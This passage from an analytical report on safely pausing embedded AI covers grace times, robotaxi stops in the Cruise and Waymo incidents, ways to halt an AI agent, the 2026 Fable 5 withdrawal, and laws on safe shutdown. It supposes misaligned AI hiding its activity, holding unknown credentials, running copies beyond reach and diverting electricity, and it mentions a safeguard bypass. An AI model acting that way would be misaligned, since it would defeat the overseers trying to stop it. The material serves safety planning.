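Here x₀ is the deviation when control stops, t is the time since then, and a measures how fast the deviation grows. (In the first section, x₀(t) meant the system's whole condition with its active functions off.) If the system can tolerate deviations up to xₘₐₓ, the grace time is

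T = (1/a) ln(xₘₐₓ/x₀)

Uncorrected deviations grew quickly in the X-29, an experimental American aircraft of the 1980s with forward-swept wings. Its computers sent up to 40 corrections a second to keep its nose from pitching up or down uncontrollably. A typical estimate of a is about 6 per second. Deviations grow slowly in an ordinary aircraft that gradually rolls into a spiral when nobody is steering. Suppose its bank angle doubles every 20 seconds, so that a is about 0.035 per second. In both cases, let the limit be 100 times the starting deviation, for example 10 degrees of pitch from a start of 0.1, or 50 degrees of bank from a start of 0.5.

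| | Fast system | Slow system |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate a | 6 per second | 0.035 per second |
| Time for the deviation to double | 0.12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Grace time | 0.77 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Extra time if the starting deviation is ten times smaller | 0.38 seconds | 66 seconds |

A pilot has a reasonable chance of noticing and correcting the slow roll. Nobody could take over the fast system in time, so its backup must already be running. Even holding the aircraft ten times more steadily beforehand adds only 0.38 seconds.

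Control may have to return even sooner. Suppose the X-29's controls can push the nose back at no more than 12 degrees a second. At a deviation of 2 degrees, the instability pushes the nose away at 6 × 2 = 12 degrees a second, so beyond 2 degrees even full control cannot bring it back. A deviation that starts at 0.1 degrees reaches 2 degrees after half a second, so control has to return within that time rather than within 0.77 seconds.

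By contrast, if a reactor's pumps stop for an hour, the water warms or boils away, but the interruption does not increase the fuel's decay heat. In the earlier boil-off example, a month of successful cooling roughly tripled the time a failure would take to uncover the fuel. In an unstable aircraft, half a second without control multiplies the deviation by 20 if a is 6 per second, and the grace time is no longer after a month of successful control because the aircraft is as unstable as before.

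One system can also switch trends. Arkema's peroxides needed steady cooling while they were cold. Above the threshold temperature, their own heat made them decompose faster, and restoring the original refrigeration might no longer have been enough.

### The cases compared

The grace times in this table are approximate and apply to the loss of the function named in the second column.

| System after the stop | What must continue | Type of dependence | Grace time | Trend in the need | Passive safe state |
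|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor after shutdown | Cooling | Power, water, supervision | Hours at first, weeks after several years | Shrinks | Fuel cool enough for dry storage |
| Aircraft without thrust | Steering and a controlled descent | Control, with some power | Seconds to minutes | Ends on landing | Parked on the ground |
| Patient whose ventilator has stopped | Breathing by other means | Power or a person's effort, supervision | Minutes | Constant until the patient recovers | Unaided breathing |
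| Arkema's stored peroxides | Refrigeration | Power, supervision | Over four hours in a warehouse, days in a trailer | Constant while cold, then grows | Peroxides used up or destroyed |
| Knight Capital's open positions | Funding and trading decisions | Control, supervision | Probably days | Ends when the positions are closed | No open positions |
| X-29 in flight without its computers | Rapid corrections | Control, power | Under a second | Grows during any interruption | Parked on the ground |

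## Driverless cars that stop and wait for a human

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop within seconds almost anywhere, and with its parking brake on it stays still without power or control. But if it has stopped in a traffic lane, other vehicles may hit it, and somebody has to get it moving again or tow it away. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff and roadside crews for this. An event that stops many cars at once can give those people far more work than they can handle.

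### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the automated driving system signals. At Level 4, which robotaxi companies aim for, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of the standard's examples, a faulty Level 4 car turns on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

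How far a faulty car can drive depends on which of its systems still work. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, sorted faults into five degraded states, listed in its report on a serious collision (Cruise, 2024).

| Degraded state | What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything needed for driving | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Driving, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip under tighter limits and returns for repair |
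| 3 | Driving, but less reliably | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Backup driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | None of the main automated driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car with a serious fault may therefore stop in a more dangerous place than a car with a minor one. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that the word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. The condition has to reduce the risk but need not make it as low as possible (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

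Under J3016, a stop in the car's own lane can count as a minimal risk condition in some circumstances. A 2022 article from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, proposes a stricter test. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is acceptable. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may still be able to roll to the shoulder, but its driving system can't detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but under the article's test it is still a failure of the system, because otherwise a system that could only ever stop in its lane would qualify as Level 4.

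Stopping is the usual choice because it removes the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, and requires little of the car. A car at 40 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stops in under four seconds and about 21 metres. Reaching the roadside takes longer and requires working sensors. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* suggests that a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once, while a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder.

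### Where a stationary car is still dangerous

On a motorway, a following driver may notice the stationary car too late. In its analysis for Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night. At 110 km/h, a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 140 metres to stop. Hazard lights help, but a bend or a lorry can hide them until the driver is closer than that. On a busy road, the grace time may be only seconds.

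A driverless car that stops on a level crossing must move before the next train arrives. In the United States, crossing signals must normally give at least 20 seconds' warning, so remote staff might have less than 20 seconds to notice the car, understand the situation and respond. Driving on, even through a lowered barrier, is safer than waiting for remote staff.

At a fire, a stopped car may be in no danger but can block a fire engine or a hose. The time available to move it then depends on the fire, which the car's driving system may have no information about. According to Koopman, interference with emergency responders was already causing tension between Cruise and San Francisco officials before the October 2023 collision.

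The hardest case is a person under the car. Moving may drag them and staying may keep a wheel on top of them, and both happened in the Cruise collision.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The most detailed account comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and later published, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by Exponent. The table gives times relative to the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian.

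| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 seconds | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 seconds | The robotaxi's software sends its first braking command |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 seconds | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car |
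| 5.8 seconds | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, but after the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The robotaxi braked because it detected something in the road ahead. According to Exponent, it would have avoided the impact only if it had started braking by the time she landed in the lane, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning signs, since the robotaxi had detected both the pedestrian and the Nissan approaching her.

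Exponent traces the second movement to two errors. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on.

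Failing to recognise the pedestrian as a person was not one of the causes. After a collision, Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, and it was designed to pull over after some collisions even on the assumption that it had hit a person.

The car reached up to 12 km/h while dragging her. It had started moving again a twentieth of a second after its first stop, too soon for anyone to intervene, and Cruise's remote staff connected while it was still moving. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating. Koopman argues that the car would have been justified in waiting briefly for remote staff, and suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly.

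The car finally stopped with a tyre on at least one of the pedestrian's legs. Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they could free her, so somebody had to supervise the car even after it had stopped. Cruise's supervision also failed in other ways. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. The remote staff apparently saw the dragging as it happened, but the message telling Cruise's crisis team about it came at 3:45 am, more than six hours later.

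These reports are limited because Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes (Smith, 2024), and because Exponent's section is heavily redacted. Still, Cruise accepted the main technical point when it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), the collision detection system could wrongly make a car move to the roadside after a crash, which could increase injuries or cause another crash.

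### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. As many as 130,000 customers lost electricity, and videos showed several robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

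Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests. Some cars had to wait for answers, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

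The help Waymo describes resembles what J3016 calls remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice but the car still does all the driving. For example, a remote assistant might look through the cameras and tell a car that the object in its lane is an empty bag. This differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from elsewhere. Remote assistance is little use if the car's driving system has failed, and it needs a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed along with the traffic signals during the power cut. That would be a common-cause failure, because the event that made the cars need help could also have delayed it.

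Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offers other possibilities, which he labels as speculation. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests. He also argues that Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4 if the driving system pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

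As the power cut continued, the city asked people to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. The pause relied on the cars still being able to drive, because switching off their driving systems would have left them where they were.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the larger outage, it began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained.

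### How one cause overwhelms the remote staff

Waymo's account doesn't give the number of stopped cars, requests or remote staff, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs 300 cars. On an ordinary day, each car drives for an average of an hour between requests, and each request takes one minute of a staff member's time. Together the cars make about five requests a minute, enough to keep five people busy, and the company employs eight. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds.

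Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. If all 300 cars were moving, they would make 50 requests a minute, but the eight staff can answer only eight a minute. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off when the moving cars make eight requests a minute, which takes 8 × 6 = 48 cars. The other 252 are stopped. Since the staff release eight cars a minute, each stop lasts an average of 252 / 8 = 31.5 minutes.

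In general, when requests exceed what the staff can answer,

stopped cars = N − cd/m

where N is the number of cars, c is the number of staff, d is the driving time between requests and m is the staff time per request. The next table compares two remedies.

| Situation | Driving time between requests | Staff | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 minutes | 8 | About 5 | About 1 minute |
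| Power cut | 6 minutes | 8 | 252 | 31.5 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 6 minutes | 16 | 204 | 13 minutes |
| Power cut, a fifth of the requests | 30 minutes | 8 | 60 | 7.5 minutes |
| Power cut, both remedies | 30 minutes | 16 | About 10 | About 1 minute |

Doubling the staff barely reduces the number of stopped cars, because cars that get an answer soon need help again. Keeping up with every request would take about 43 people, over five times the usual number. Reducing the number of requests works much better here, which supports Waymo's decision to give its cars more information about power cuts. But this approach helps only with causes the developer has anticipated.

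The queue also builds much faster than it clears. About 160 cars stop in the first six minutes of the power cut. Once the signals work again and each car needs help only once an hour, the eight staff take about 50 minutes to clear the backlog.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a car can leave as soon as it has an answer. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others in December. If five cars are stuck in a line and the staff help the front one last, none of them can move until the fifth answer. The staff would need to handle the line as a whole, starting at the front.

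### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. They all belonged to Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The city's traffic police said that reports began arriving at 8:57 pm, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on the website Oddity Central. Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. More than a week later, the article still described the cause as unknown.

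If a fault disables the driving system, remote advice can't move the car and someone has to go to it, so the queue clears far more slowly. If ten crews each needed 15 minutes to reach and move a car, they would take two and a half hours to clear 100 cars. Eight remote assistants, each answering one request a minute, could deal with 100 cars in less than 13 minutes.

A traffic jam can have a similar effect even when the cars have no fault at first. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that the cars that ran out of charge blocked traffic.

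A waiting robotaxi uses electricity for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If it has 10 kilowatt-hours left and uses 3 kilowatts, its battery will last three hours and twenty minutes. Until then a remote assistant may be able to get it moving. After that, a tow truck has to reach it through the same traffic.

### Stopping compared with driving on in doubt

Waymo argues that a car in doubt should stop and ask before it acts, and it attributes its confirmation requests to "an abundance of caution". The Cruise collision is strong evidence for this view in one situation, because the car would have done less harm by staying still after it hit something it could not identify. The Machine Record's account of the July stoppage also fits this view, since it reports no injuries. However, a stranded car can do harm that nobody traces back to it, for example by delaying an ambulance.

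The evidence on dark signals is less clear. Waymo mentions no collisions among its 7,000 crossings, but doesn't say there were none. Even if there were none, 7,000 crossings would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a collision rate above roughly 1 in 2,300. Waymo's account of the power cut also lacks the crash and delay figures needed for a fair comparison between cars that stopped at such signals and similar cars that drove on.

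The argument for stopping also weakens as more cars stop. One car waiting 30 seconds at a dark signal causes little trouble, but 252 cars waiting half an hour each can block the roads that ambulances and fire engines need. Axios raises the same concern about robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire. A developer that tests each stop separately could approve each one without finding that many stops at once can block a city's roads.

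Koopman thinks a backup driver in each car would have prevented or reduced many mass strandings. That would remove the shared queue, but also much of the commercial reason for a driverless taxi. Smith instead wants developers, regulators and local officials to plan together for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. The need for such planning is growing as fleets spread. By August 2026 Waymo had deployed cars in 15 US cities, and they were still encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

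## What it means to pause an AI, and what the law requires

When Waymo paused its San Francisco service in December 2025, its driving software kept running. Switching that software off would also have been a pause, but a far more disruptive one. In this report, a pause is a stop to an AI's operation, or to its power to act, that somebody intends to reverse. An embedded AI controls, supervises or advises on the running of a larger system, such as a reactor's cooling. The effect of a pause on that system depends on which part of the AI stops.

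### Five acts called pausing

An AI agent, an AI that can act through software tools, has at least two parts. The model is a trained network that produces text, including instructions such as "close valve 4". A conventional program sends requests to the model and carries out its instructions, using the accounts and tools the program has permission to use. Perez notes that the model's output becomes an action only through this program. The two parts often run on computers belonging to different firms. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers and cannot be shut down by unplugging one machine.

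Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt an agent. The table covers five, arranged by the act that people might call a pause.

| Act | What stops | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping new model output | New instructions | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Revoking permission to act | Use of a particular tool or account | The model and the program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer (the organisation using the agent) |
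| Stopping the agent's program | New actions by that copy of the program | The model, for its other users, and tasks already scheduled elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| Withdrawing the model from all customers | The model's answers to everyone | Customers' programs, actions already under way and other models | Model provider |
| Cutting power to the computers | Everything on those computers, once any backup power runs out | Copies elsewhere and all outside effects | Data centre or electricity utility |

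Suppose an agent managing the water in a plant opens a drain valve on a 60-tonne tank, intending to close it after ten minutes. The water leaves at 2 tonnes a minute. Somebody pauses the agent after four minutes, when 52 tonnes remain. If the pause stops the model's output, the agent never sends the instruction to close the valve, and the tank is empty 26 minutes later. If the pause removes the agent's permission to use the valve, the agent may be able to report the falling level but can't close the valve. Stopping the program or withdrawing the model also leaves the valve open. Cutting the power does the same and may corrupt the logs staff would use to find out why.

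If the agent had instead sent a single instruction to open the valve for ten minutes, and a separately powered controller beside the tank kept the time, the valve would close on schedule after any of the five acts. Anyone planning a pause therefore needs to know which of the agent's tasks are half finished and which will finish without it. A pause also does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages, placing orders or changing records.

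The remaining site on Perez's list is the processors. Export controls restrict who can acquire them but not how their owners run them. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. For an embedded AI, this could recreate the problem with the valves on Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. A lapse would be fail-safe against a dangerous AI, but the plant would lose whatever function the AI was performing, perhaps without anyone having decided to stop the AI.

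The wrong person can also order a pause. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If an embedded AI obeyed commands so readily, an attacker could shut off a plant's sustaining function just by asking.

### Why cutting the power is slow

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. It treats a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

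1. The developer or deployer detects the problem, unless the AI conceals what it is doing.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the AI from the network or revokes its credentials, but it may hold credentials that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies may be running on computers that the developer doesn't control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site, unless the operator is unwilling or unreachable. A court order could overcome a refusal but would take time.
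5. Authorities compel network companies to cut the site off, but one missed connection can defeat the attempt.
6. The utility, the grid operator or the government disconnects the site from the grid, but backup power may keep it running.

The last obstacle is practical. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Authorities can also include backup power in their plans. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports on an order that lets a power distributor direct large customers to switch to their backup supplies if necessary.

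Colgan and colleagues therefore see the courts as the realistic route if private firms won't act voluntarily, and disconnection from the grid as a weak fallback at best. They mainly consider a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that someone can identify. In their example, an agent that a mid-sized firm runs on rented computers gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. They accept that a power cut would probably fail against an agent that could move to other computers faster than officials could issue an order.

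Backup power protects a plant that depends on an embedded AI, and it also makes the AI harder to stop. If a data centre has two days of diesel, a plant that depends on an AI there has up to two days after a grid failure to arrange an alternative. If the AI is the danger and someone cuts the grid supply to stop it, it can keep running for the same two days. Cutting the backup supply as well would stop it sooner, but would also stop any other service that uses the same computers.

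### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models.

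Accounts of the notice differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) describes the 90 minutes as the time left before federal restrictions would follow, so the official and the source may be describing different stages of the dispute.

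The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, roughly nine hours after the 1 pm call and less than five after the directive. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the withdrawal as coming at a few hours' notice with no transition period.

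US citizens lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter meant taking the models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal. All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

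Detailed evidence of the effect on users is scarce. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, a less authoritative source, reports that software using Fable 5 received "404" (not found) errors, and advises developers to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that such controls can also cover automatic requests from a company's internal tools and autonomous agents. Unlike a person, an unattended agent that receives an error can switch to another model only if someone has programmed it to.

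The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. A customer who used Fable 5 to maintain control software would therefore have had reason to test the model again before relying on it.

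The withdrawal is strong evidence that a widely used model can disappear within hours for reasons unrelated to a customer's system, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a plant that depended on the model for safety. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, hardly long enough for a careful operator to test it and give it a safety function, and customers could switch to other models. Neither Anthropic nor Axios reports any injury or loss of a safety function. It would be a harder test if a model that operators had relied on for years suddenly disappeared along with its close substitutes.

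Mythos 5 came closer to performing a safety function, because its users were defending computer networks. They, too, had had the model for only three days when they lost it for at least two weeks. An attack that Mythos 5 would have caught might have succeeded while it was unavailable, but it would be hard to show that the withdrawal was to blame.

### What the law says about a safe halt

The government stopped Fable 5 with an export-control measure because the United States had no law for stopping a running AI. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The table includes these three, two US bills that failed or have not passed, and an older US law that doesn't mention AI.

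| Instrument | Status | What it says about stopping safely |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | In force, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply | The system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state" |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The recipient of a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | Allows temporary suspension after a serious incident but sets no shutdown sequence |
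| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted as of October | Regulators must consider backup systems and critical infrastructure when writing the rules |
| California's S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers would have had to consider disruption to critical infrastructure |
| US workplace safety law, 29 U.S.C. 662 | In force | Allows people to remain so that work can stop "in a safe and orderly manner" |

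Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to build in a stop button or a similar procedure for the human overseer, but no public authority has the power to use it. High-risk AI includes safety components used to manage road traffic and to supply water, gas, heating or electricity, so the article covers some embedded AI.

The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify what has to be safe. On a narrow reading, only the AI must stop cleanly, with its files intact and no task half finished, even if the plant it had been cooling then overheats. On a broader reading, the plant must be safe as well. The broader reading fits the Act better, because under Article 14 human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But the Act doesn't specify how long a plant must stay safe after someone presses the button.

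Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk AI if it has reason to think that using the AI as instructed may present a risk. The article makes no exception for a plant whose safe state depends on that AI, so an operator could comply by suspending the AI at once and lose the cooling. The article doesn't require the operator to start a substitute first, though a sensible operator would.

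Companies and regulators still have time to settle these questions. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The US bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), deals more directly with dependence on AI. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as graduated measures, including moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. The US House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July 2026, and Perez reports that it then went to a subcommittee.

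These safeguards apply to the rules that the Secretary writes in advance. The bill also lets the Secretary order an emergency shutdown after a serious incident, such as an AI interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not repeat the duty to consider backups or critical infrastructure. The AI company would have to notify users as soon as practicable after the order, but the bill sets no minimum notice period before the shutdown. A water utility that rents an AI might learn of the order only when the AI stops.

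The appeal procedure would not help the utility much either. Only the AI company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it would have 48 hours to do so. The Secretary would have another five days to decide, and the shutdown would stay in effect in the meantime. Five days is longer than most of the grace times in the earlier comparison of systems. This delay may be reasonable if the AI is dangerous, but the utility would have to keep its water supply safe without waiting for the result.

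US workplace law is more practical, although Congress wrote it for human workers. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The order must let people stay if they are needed to shut down safely or to keep a continuous process able to resume. However, this exception refers to individuals, so it would be hard to use it to keep an AI running, even one needed for a safe shutdown.

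A law on pausing AI should also say when the AI may return. In 2020, US regulators lifted the order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX only after specifying the corrective action each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez finds no equivalent in AI law. While the models were offline in June, officials and Anthropic had to work out what changes would be enough to bring them back. According to Axios, two federal agencies rejected the company's first changes.

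### A reversible order can have irreversible effects

Whoever orders a pause can usually cancel it by restoring the AI's permissions, program or power, but that does not return the plant to its earlier condition. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent takes moments, but the plants need days to recover.

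Stopping a system can also cause the damage, as it did at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. The hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 am the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

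Shutting down the locomotive was reversible, and starting another one could have kept the air brakes supplied. But once the train was rolling towards the town, restoring the air supply might not have stopped it in time. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

The condition for reversing a pause in time is

p + r < T

where p is the time until somebody cancels the pause, r is the time that the restored function then needs to take effect, and T is the grace time.

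Defensive software can trigger this kind of pause automatically. If it detects signs that an attacker has taken over a computer, it can isolate the computer by blocking almost all network traffic to and from it. It typically leaves one connection open so that security staff can investigate and release the computer. In an office, a false alarm might interrupt somebody's work for a morning.

Suppose instead that the computer runs an AI that controls the refrigeration in a warehouse of organic peroxides like Arkema's, and that the compressors stop if they lose contact with it. The grace time is four hours. The software isolates the computer at 02:00. An analyst sees the alert at 05:50, recognises a false alarm and releases the computer at once, ten minutes before the grace time ends. But the compressors need 20 minutes to start cooling the warehouse again, so cooling resumes at 06:10, after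 the peroxides have passed their threshold temperature. By then, restoring the refrigeration may not be enough.

Leaving a suspect computer connected can be just as dangerous. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. Defensive software that waited for human approval before isolating a computer could give an attacker time to disable a plant's last protection.

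If the grace time is several hours, it may be better to isolate the computer first and review the decision afterwards, provided the review has a deadline. In the warehouse example, the analyst must release the computer, or staff must restore the cooling another way, within 3 hours 40 minutes. The defensive software cannot calculate that deadline from network traffic, so the plant's engineers have to supply it, and somebody has to be on duty to meet it. If the computer were stabilising an aircraft like the X-29, the grace time would be under a second and any review would come too late.

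## Who or what takes over when the AI is paused

When somebody pauses an embedded AI, its work may still need doing. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that simply stopping an AI that is controlling a car or an aircraft may be extremely unsafe. They suggest treating a shutdown as safe if it leads to "a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". Shutting down then becomes part of a handover of the AI's function to a fallback, which may be a person, a simpler machine or another AI.

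This proposal describes where a handover should end but sets no time limit. A technician might find it easy to run a refrigerated warehouse by hand, but if the technician lives five hours away and the chemicals overheat in four, the handover fails.

### The handover condition

If an AI stops without warning, its fallback can prevent harm only if

detection + decision + arrival + takeover < T

where T is the grace time. Detection is the time until a person or an automatic monitor notices that the AI has stopped. Decision is the time it takes to choose a fallback and authorise it, and arrival is the time until the necessary people or equipment are in place. Takeover lasts until the fallback's actions have an effect, so it includes the 20 minutes that the compressors in the earlier warehouse example needed to start cooling.

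The real deadline may come before T, as with the falling load in the first section. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time.

Delays within an organisation can use up much of the time available for a takeover before anyone sets off. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI company might lose control of its own coding agent. In one scenario, staff send the right stop command too late because approval is slow or the warning is stuck in a queue. The same delays would hold up a fallback. The scenario was reconstructed from public documents, but something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where the emergency centre took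 more than five hours to learn what Unit 1's operators already knew about the condenser.

Detection is harder if the AI gets worse instead of stopping. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation. The AI keeps answering on time, so a monitor that checks only whether answers arrive misses the problem. If a failing AI has let a warehouse warm halfway to its temperature limit, roughly half the grace time has gone before anyone pauses the AI.

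A planned pause is much easier because staff can start the fallback and check that it works before they stop the AI. The grace time then matters only if the fallback later fails.

### Moving to a passive safe state

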